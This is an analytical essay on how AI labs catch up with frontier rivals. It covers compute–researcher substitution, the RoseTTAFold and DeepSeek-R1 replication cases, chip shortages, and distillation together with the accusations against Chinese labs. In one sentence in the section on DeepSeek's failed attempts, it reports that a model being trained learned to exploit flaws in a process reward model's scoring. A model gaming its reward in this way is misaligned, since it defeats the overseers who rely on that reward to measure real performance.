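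DeepSeek's experience also supports using medium-sized tests. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh of the 30.8 million GPU-hours that Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Sanderson and colleagues describe as performing similarly or worse. The models differ in too many ways to credit any one method with the whole saving. Two of DeepSeek's important innovations were its version of mixture-of-experts and a memory-saving attention design. By Barnett's estimates, and assuming 25 percent utilisation, the published experiments for each would have taken roughly a twentieth as many GPU-hours as V3's training run.

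A shortage of chips may have encouraged DeepSeek to look for such methods. Barnett expects labs under a strict compute limit to stop weak experiments earlier and favour innovations that need less compute. That would help a follower, though leaders could adopt the same methods once the follower published them.

Small tests may also be more useful for data than for architectures. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including synthetic data, explains much of recent progress. Capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and algorithms that need scale can't easily explain that. Olmo 3's team spent heavily on choosing data mixtures, and a lab can compare many mixtures on small models. Epoch AI cautions that the benefits of better data could also depend on scale.

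A rival's release can also take the place of a large test. A follower that learns which method the rival used can keep working on it even if it does poorly in the follower's own small tests.

### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

Good researchers can design more informative experiments and discard bad ideas before testing them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by raising compute per employee by more than 1 percent, the elasticity is above 1, and compute and labor are substitutes. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. If it is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions.

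Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reports two opposite results from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimate an elasticity of 2.58 when they count all research compute, but −0.10 when they count how many experiments a firm can run near the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is not statistically different from 0.

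The effect of these numbers on a compute-poor lab is easier to see in an example. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort, here with equal weights:

effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity. Suppose the leader has one unit of each input and the follower has a tenth of the compute. The table shows how many researchers the follower would need to match the leader's effort.

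| Elasticity σ | Researchers needed, relative to the leader |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many |
| 0.89 | about 25 times as many |
| below about 0.77 | no number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu got the value 0.89 in one of their checks, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but in this one compute and researchers are weak complements instead of strong substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a wide margin of error.

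A more basic problem with the second version is that it assumes research compute was always a third of training compute, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. This gives every firm the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the share has changed. At the Allen Institute, the ratio of development compute to final training compute rose more than eightfold between two generations of models.

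Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but doesn't model this possibility.

### Cheaper experiments and shorter runs

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue that a fixed stock of chips need not hold research back for long. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They can also shorten final runs. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a lab could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

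Whitfill and Wu's second version contradicts part of this. If a lab uses better algorithms to build more capable models, the experiments it needs also get larger, and the number it can run near the frontier stays the same. Eth and Davidson admit that past progress may have depended on growing compute, because each new scale offered new, easy improvements. They had estimated that each doubling of total research effort would double software efficiency one to four times. To allow for fixed hardware, they lower this to between half a doubling and two doublings.

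Their argument applies better to a follower than to a leader. A follower trying to match an existing model has a fixed target, so better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both the final run (F in the earlier formula) and the experiments that go with it. The leader tends to use the same gains to train a larger model, which makes the follower's next target harder to reach.

### If leaders can run more AI researchers

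AI systems that do research run on chips, so they give the lab with the most compute an advantage that human researchers don't. How much they widen the gap depends on how easily researchers can substitute for experiments. If the two are close substitutes, the leader can speed up its work directly by running more copies of these systems. If they are strong complements, most of the copies would have to wait for experiments, and the leader's advantage would depend mainly on its experiment compute, as it does now.

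AI systems that do research could also learn to predict the results of large training runs from much smaller experiments. At first, this would benefit the lab that built the systems. Labs with less compute would benefit as soon as they had access to equally good ones.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut language-model training time by 1 percent, according to Whitfill and Wu. Large gains in one part of training can also have a limited effect overall. If two processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute use falls by only 45 percent.

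Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The gain would have to be at least 15 percent per point for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The estimate is rough because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising.

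The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much a private model helps a leader. Suppose the leader's internal model is five points ahead of the best one a follower can use. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, the leader's research is about 1.5 times as productive as it would be with the follower's model. If each point raises it by 15 percent, the leader's research is twice as productive. A follower can reduce this advantage by paying to use the leader's released models, but only while the leader releases its best models and lets the follower use them.

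## Cases of labs reproducing a rival's advance

A few attempts to copy a rival's advance are documented well enough to date both the search for a training recipe and the training run. The most complete records are of attempts to copy AlphaFold 2, which academics partly reproduced in 2021, and OpenAI's o1, which several companies followed within months. In both cases, the final training run took only a small part of the total time.

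### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in early December 2020 at the conference for CASP14, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, set out to match AlphaFold 2. The group published its own program, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its method.

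Until then, the academics had only what DeepMind had told the conference. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five points:

- AlphaFold 2 started from raw alignments of related protein sequences, where earlier programs used statistics calculated from them.
- It used attention in place of convolution, which mainly combines neighbouring positions.
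- It passed information back and forth between two "tracks", one for the sequence and one for a map of distances within the protein.
- It then refined the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
- Training ran end to end, so an error in the final structure led to corrections in every part of the network.

Because the five ideas were only an outline, Baek and colleagues tested different combinations of them and many ways of passing information between parts of the network. A two-track version was considerably better than the group's previous program. Adding a third track, for three-dimensional coordinates, improved the results again. The third track was the group's own idea, since AlphaFold 2 processed coordinates only after it had finished with the other two tracks.

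RoseTTAFold's final run took four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 43,000 GPU-hours. Those four weeks were roughly an eighth of the time between DeepMind's presentation and the RoseTTAFold paper, so the search was probably the main delay. Epoch AI estimated from a chart that RoseTTAFold's average TM-score on the CASP14 proteins was 80.3 and AlphaFold 2's was 90.2. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, and 100 is a perfect match.

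Limited hardware, as well as missing knowledge, may have contributed to the ten-point gap. The group's chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so the network learned from fragments totaling 260 amino acids. Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware may have kept their models too small. They also mention that DeepMind used several GPUs for days to make a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes on one GPU for a protein of moderate size.

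It is unclear whether RoseTTAFold took less compute to train than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2. For RoseTTAFold, Epoch AI assumes that a V100 chip can do about 30 trillion operations per second, but the chip's specialised matrix units can do 125 trillion. If the training used those units at the 30 percent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes, RoseTTAFold took about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

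Once outsiders had the full method, they built a model about as accurate as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's release did not include the training code (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024, *ScaleFold*), so a project called OpenFold wrote its own. In a test described in *OpenProteinSet*, OpenFold, trained on 44 A100 chips, averaged 73.8 on 90 targets from the next CASP competition, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. (These scores use a different accuracy measure from the TM-score.) The difference is far smaller than the margin of error, and OpenFold did at least as well on half of the targets.

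Publishing the method therefore seems to have removed most of the accuracy gap. But the OpenFold team also had AlphaFold 2's published weights, which the RoseTTAFold team did not. It used them to predict structures for part of its training data, because training everything from scratch would have cost too much.

Other groups then made AlphaFold 2's training much faster. The original training took 11 days. Eight months after DeepMind's paper, *FastFold* (2022) cut this to 67 hours on up to 512 A100s. By 2024, Zhu and colleagues had reduced the first stage alone from seven days to ten hours on 2,080 H100s. A team trying to match AlphaFold 2 in early 2021 could not have used these speedups, because they came from studying a training procedure that DeepMind had not yet published.

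### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, and that its answers improved with more training and more time to reason. It did not publish the details of the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Competitors knew roughly what to aim for, but had to work out the rewards, the training questions and the order of the training stages.

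DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online on 20 November, and Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview later that month. Google followed in December with an experimental "thinking" version of Gemini. DeepSeek released the finished R1, with its weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give these scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
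|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.6 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.9 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 54.5 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | not listed | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | not listed | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answers. It was somewhat behind in science and code editing and far behind in factual recall, which depends more on what a model learned in pretraining. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 80 percent. DeepSeek took o1's benchmark scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

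#### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with the base model of V3 and gave it questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A set of rules gave each answer a reward for being correct and for using the required format, and training strengthened the answers that scored above the average for their group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

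DeepSeek had published this algorithm, called GRPO, earlier in 2024. The usual alternative needs a second network, often about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how well an answer will turn out. GRPO saves memory and compute by doing without this second network.

Over 10,400 training steps, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages that alternated fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning. The first stage used only a few thousand readable examples and produced a model that scored 59.0 percent on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Three more stages raised the score to 79.8 percent.

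The final runs were cheap:

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, a total of less than 12 days. Training V3 had taken 19 times as many GPU-hours. On the same 512 chips, it would have taken about 227 days, which is longer than the time between the releases of o1's preview and R1.

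#### What failed along the way

The $294,000 figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models repeated themselves and failed to use the extra reasoning effectively. The method began to work on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. The team also tested a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips before committing to the full-size run.

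This is a practical example of a method whose benefits may not appear in small tests. A lab with only enough compute to experiment on 7-billion-parameter models might have abandoned it. But the effect can apparently appear at that size if the base model has had the right training. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, and the resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-following version.

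DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning and not only the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, and retraining the scorer took more compute. In another attempt, the team used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that explores many possible continuations before choosing one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's account, lists the difficulty of training the network that guides the search as one obstacle.

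Researchers had considered both ideas promising, and o1's release did not rule them out. DeepSeek says its failures do not prove that the approaches can't work. But its paper described a simple method that did work, so the next lab to follow didn't have to start with the alternatives.

DeepSeek has not published the compute for its experiments. For Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, experiments used 11 times as much compute as final runs. At that ratio, R1 would have needed about 1.6 million GPU-hours of experiments, which would take 512 chips 132 days. R1 came out 130 days after o1's preview, but the close match is a coincidence, since DeepSeek had more than 512 chips and probably started before the preview. The estimate still shows that a lab could take four months to catch up even if its final training run took only 12 days.

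#### Why the base model mattered

DeepSeek already had most of what it needed when it saw o1. The training text for its base model, V3, ended in July 2024, before o1 existed. That text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked solutions, so V3 could already produce some correct answers for reinforcement learning to strengthen. If DeepSeek had needed to train a new base model after seeing o1, it would have had to collect data and complete a training run of about two months on 2,048 chips within the same four months.

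The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), concludes that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning. In DeepSeek's view, this potential is brought out by hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute for reinforcement learning. The result on small models fits this explanation, because the same kind of training did not help them as much.

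V3 may also have benefited from text generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers by OpenAI models. These answers came from models older than o1, so V3 could not have learned from them how o1 reasons.

A lab with a strong base model and more chips might have been faster still. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. No published record confirms this, but Epoch AI finds it believable. Anthropic did not release a model with a reasoning mode until February 2025. If the rumour is true, reproducing the method took about two weeks, and the rest of the five-month lag had other causes, such as training a releasable model, testing it and deciding when to launch.

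### Latecomers with plenty of chips

xAI and Meta had plenty of chips but started behind the leaders, so their histories help to separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of compute. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company soon had more than 100,000 H100s in its Colossus cluster. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which had a reasoning mode. This was five months after o1's preview and a month after DeepSeek had come close to o1 with reinforcement learning on 512 chips.

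xAI did not get to a reasoning model sooner than DeepSeek, despite having about 200 times as many chips in one cluster. This may be partly because xAI was also training a new and much larger base model, while DeepSeek could concentrate on post-training once V3 was ready. Still, the comparison suggests that the main limit on the spread of reasoning models in those months was learning how to train them, rather than a lack of chips. A lab with modest resources could learn this about as quickly as a rich one.

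Chips also helped xAI by letting it release competitive models before its methods were as good as the leading labs'. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, meaning other labs got more capability from the same training compute. A lab with less compute and equally inefficient methods would have ended up with a much weaker model.

Meta took longer. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the press later reported that people inside Meta had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, in favour of a closed model. Meta hired heavily for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, headed by Alexandr Wang. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Axios called Meta's first AI model under Wang.

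Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips during this period, so a shortage of compute cannot explain why it took a year to replace Llama 4. Its organisation and methods are more likely causes, and its methods for Llama 3.1 had already been much less efficient than DeepSeek's. Hiring from rivals can bring in unpublished knowledge, but the new researchers still need time to apply it. The day before Muse Spark came out, Epoch AI wrote that the results of Meta's hiring spree were still to be seen. Meta also changed its staff, plans and models in the same year, so it is impossible to tell from its history how much each change contributed.

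Even OpenAI has had to catch up with a rival. Before GPT-5, Anthropic's models had consistently beaten OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI was under pressure to respond. Epoch AI believes this pressure led OpenAI to put as much post-training as it could into a model smaller than GPT-4.5. More post-training would have needed data that OpenAI did not have, or more experiments than its time and compute allowed. A larger pretraining run would have delayed post-training by months.

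OpenAI seems to have used the same shortcut as DeepSeek, despite having one of the largest compute budgets in the industry. This is Epoch AI's interpretation, not OpenAI's account. If Epoch AI is right, compute for experiments can limit how quickly even a frontier lab responds to a rival.

### DeepSeek's V4 and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek's next flagship took much longer than R1. The company released V3 in December 2024 and preview versions of V4 in April 2026, 16 months later, with updates to V3 in between. The industry had expected V4 around the Lunar New Year in February, according to TVN24's *Dynamiczny rozwój AI w Chinach. DeepSeek pomija Amerykanów*, a Polish summary of Reuters reporting. V4 came about two months later than that, though industry expectations are only a rough guide to a lab's own schedule.

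The reports give two main explanations, both about chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek first tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers in 2025. The results were not good enough, so the company switched some of the training to Nvidia chips, allegedly smuggled into China. The work began to make progress only after the switch.

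Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report from April, attributes the delay to the months DeepSeek spent rewriting its software to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company tuned the model in detail for the hardware. According to the report, adding a Chinese chip to an existing system for training and running models often takes a long period of research.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. DeepSeek could have trained V4 largely on Nvidia chips and then spent months preparing it to serve users on Huawei's. Reuters' sources said that DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, several weeks' head start to adapt their software to the model, while Nvidia and AMD got no early access. A senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in mainland China, which could violate export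 controls, and that it might claim to have used Huawei chips instead. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, and American officials have an interest in how the public sees the controls, so the details remain uncertain.

If the reports are broadly right, much of V4's delay came from getting DeepSeek's existing recipe for large models to work on unfamiliar hardware. The teams that followed AlphaFold 2 and o1 did not have this problem. In the delay formula, failed training attempts on new chips add to the experiments, poor utilisation lengthens the final run, and preparing to serve the model adds to D, the delays that more chips would not shorten. Knowing how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models would not have removed these delays, because both companies use different chips from DeepSeek.

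Adapting software to new hardware may become easier. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools have cut the time it takes from months to weeks. A lab also has to do the basic work only once for each kind of chip, so DeepSeek's work on V4 should help with later models.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. Until those chips arrive and work well, DeepSeek has to fit both experiments and final runs into the capacity it already has.

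At a conference in Beijing, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent at most, The Decoder reports. Leading researchers at the conference said that Chinese models could not keep pace with American ones without better hardware. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Lin's estimate is compatible with the fast copying of o1 because it is about overtaking the leading labs, which is much harder than staying a few months behind them. People who run AI labs and want more chips have a reason to stress the compute shortage. But admitting to investors and customers that a rival is pulling ahead can hurt a lab, and Z.ai's own compute shortage supports Tang's concern.

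### Release dates and missing failures

Case histories usually measure the lag from one public announcement to another, but these dates can be far from when the work began or ended. The table shows how much the choice of dates changes the measured lag for RoseTTAFold and R1.

| Follower | Counted from | Counted to | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2's presentation | publication | 32 |
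| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2's presentation | first public blind tests | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1's preview | DeepSeek's own preview | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1's preview | full release | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | December 2024 version of o1 | full release | 5 |

RoseTTAFold was already making predictions in CAMEO, a continuous public test of protein structure-prediction programs, on 15 May 2021, two months before its paper appeared. Counting up to the paper's publication therefore overstates how long the copy took. Counting from the release of the CASP results understates the lag between the two working systems, because entrants submit their predictions months earlier. DeepMind had a working AlphaFold 2 well before anyone outside could start to copy it, so that lag was longer than 24 weeks.

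The five-week lag for R1 is the shortest because it is counted from the release of the o1 version that R1 matched. It is the correct figure for how long OpenAI's best released model stayed ahead on these tests, but a poor measure of how long copying took, since DeepSeek had already been working from the earlier preview for three months when that version came out.

DeepSeek may have started before o1 came out. It already had GRPO, and Guo and colleagues link their experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B to the period before o1's launch, though it is unclear whether they ran the experiment then or only chose a base model released then. If they ran it before the launch, DeepSeek had found part of the method independently, and its research took longer than the 19 weeks.

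Unreported failures are another source of error, because labs announce the copies that work and rarely mention the ones they abandon. If ten labs tried to reproduce an advance, and four succeeded after four months while the other six gave up, the published cases would suggest a typical lag of four months, even though most of the labs never caught up. The cases here are famous because the copies succeeded, so they probably make imitation look faster and more reliable than it is.

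Even successful labs rarely record their failures as openly as DeepSeek did. Without such a record, outsiders see only a 12-day training run and can easily mistake its cost for the cost of copying o1. Mansfield's study of ordinary industrial products avoided part of this problem because its sample included 14 products that no competitor had yet imitated. A fair sample for AI would likewise have to start from the leaders' advances and include those nobody has matched.

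## What training on a frontier model's outputs saves

A lab that can't find out how a rival trained its model may still be able to train its own model on the rival model's outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation mainly saves the work of preparing data, and for small models it can also replace most of the reinforcement learning. It shortens pretraining much less, and the lab can't begin distilling until it has access to the rival's model.

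### Learning from probabilities or from text

In strict distillation, the student model learns the teacher's probability for every possible next token. At each position in a text, training reduces

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

where the sum covers every token w in the vocabulary, p(w) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(w) is the student's. If the teacher gives "cat" 60 percent and "dog" 30 percent, the student learns both figures. If the student has only the teacher's finished text, p is 1 for the token that appears there and 0 for all others, so each token teaches it less.

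A rival can't do strict distillation on a closed model, because companies that sell access don't provide the full probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A follower can still use a teacher in several ways:

| Use of the teacher | What the follower needs | What it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|
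| Matching probabilities in pretraining | the teacher's weights | the training run |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | the teacher's text | data preparation, and reinforcement learning for small students |
| Writing practice tasks | the teacher's text | data preparation |
| Grading the student's answers | the teacher's text | the search for rewards that work |

The teacher's answers also help a little with the rest of the search because they give the follower examples of good reasoning, but they don't reveal the settings or training stages that produced it.

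A follower that has only a frontier model's text, without its probabilities, may not lose much. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching the teacher's probabilities raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student's scores by 4.3 points in competition mathematics and 3.7 in programming. At 4 billion parameters the mathematics score did not change, although it had started at only 48 percent and so had room to improve. At 8 billion it fell by a point. The strongest teacher is also not always the best. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) reports that distillation improved pretraining with every teacher, but that beyond a certain strength, better teachers helped less than weaker ones.

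### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented savings come from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, although Epoch AI describes the models as learning from R1's full output probabilities. The results therefore also apply to a lab that can see only another model's text, provided the text includes the reasoning.

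The table compares R1 with four models trained on its outputs, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The last row shows a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
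| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

Training the 32-billion-parameter student took very little compute. DeepSeek trained it on the examples two or three times, which would take roughly 1,900 to 2,800 H800 GPU-hours at 25 percent utilisation. The 512 chips that trained R1 could do that in under six hours. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone went through more than 10,000 steps. If each step used 512 answers, as DeepSeek's settings indicate, that model generated over 5 million answers during training, and it still scored lower than the student on every benchmark.

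Other results also show an advantage, though its size varies. On average, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat its counterpart by 13 points, but a similar comparison at the French company Mistral gave a lead of less than 2 points, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). Very few examples can be enough for a narrow skill. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 920 old AIME problems, with one R1 answer to each. About 15 percent of the answers were wrong, yet the resulting model beat three leading open models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone.

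### Why the saving depends on the benchmark

Epoch AI estimates how much pretraining compute is saved by distillation by comparing distilled models with other models that reach the same scores. The estimated saving is several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH.

DeepSeek's scores show the same contrast. On GPQA, the 14-billion-parameter student only matches DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length and uses 37 billion parameters for each token. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scores 83.9 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for GPT-4o, once OpenAI's flagship.

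Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of subjects in R1's training examples for the students. Almost half of the examples were mathematics problems, while only about 1 percent covered science and related subjects. The two smallest students had also started from versions of Qwen2.5 that specialise in mathematics, so they had some of their skill before training on R1's outputs. GPQA also depends more on factual knowledge, and a small model can store less of it.

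Scores on MATH-500 are also close to the maximum, where a difference of a few points can reflect a very large difference in compute. The saving on MATH is therefore weak evidence of how much compute a follower would need to match a frontier model in general.

Even the several-fold saving on GPQA comes partly from reasoning at length, which a lab can also train a model to do without a teacher model. The 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored within 3 points of the distilled one on MATH-500 and about 7 points below it on GPQA. The gap was much larger on AIME, where the distilled model scored 26 points higher.

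### Savings across many skills

Epoch AI also looked for cases where a cheaper model kept most of a larger model's ability across many subjects. It says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means about a sixth of the pretraining compute.

Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved in training Olmo 3, because the team's careful choice of data and its own reinforcement learning must also have contributed. The token count also leaves out the compute used to generate Olmo 3's synthetic data, which was roughly as much as all the final runs used. Including it would cut the saving to about threefold, unless the competing models also needed a lot of unreported synthetic data.

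OpenAI's "mini" models are another rough guide, if they are several times smaller than the full versions. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. OpenAI, unlike a rival, can also train them on everything its larger models produce, including the probabilities those models assign to each possible next token.

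Epoch AI guesses from this evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

In the growth model based on Whitfill and colleagues' equations, a follower that knew all the leader's methods but had a tenth of its compute was about 13 months behind. A threefold saving from distillation would cut this lag to about seven months, and a fivefold saving to about four, before adding the time for the final run. The best open models also lag by four months on average on Epoch AI's index, so distillation could plausibly explain much of the difference between the growth model's estimate and the observed lag. However, this assumes that the saving applies to everything the index measures.

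### The accusations against Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese labs of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models, in violation of its terms of service:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
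| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but its evidence comes from internal records that outsiders can't check. It also argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models, and that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it has long supported.

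In a 12 February letter to a congressional committee, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, three US security agencies said in September that large-scale distillation had significantly shortened Chinese companies' development times.

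China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Chinese officials had told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has also threatened countermeasures if the US uses the allegations to hold back Chinese industry.

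American developers distill Chinese models. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. American developers also distill each other's models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly".

#### How much the exchanges could teach

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is over 20 times the data DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, and thinks this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens.

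Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its next flagship. At his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the total for R1's students. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model by then, so a similar amount of data would have added less.

The quantity of outputs is only a rough measure of how much they help. Lambert says that researchers have often seen a teacher's answers make a student worse, and that fitting them into a training recipe is a research problem. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. A lab that is catching up may have to test several teachers, which uses some of the experiment time that distillation was meant to save.

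### What followers still have to train themselves

Distillation gives a lab that is catching up a starting point for reinforcement learning. Its model then has to learn from its own attempts, which Lambert points out another model can't generate for it. Recent training recipes fit his account. Z.ai's GLM-5 went through several stages of reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also went through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

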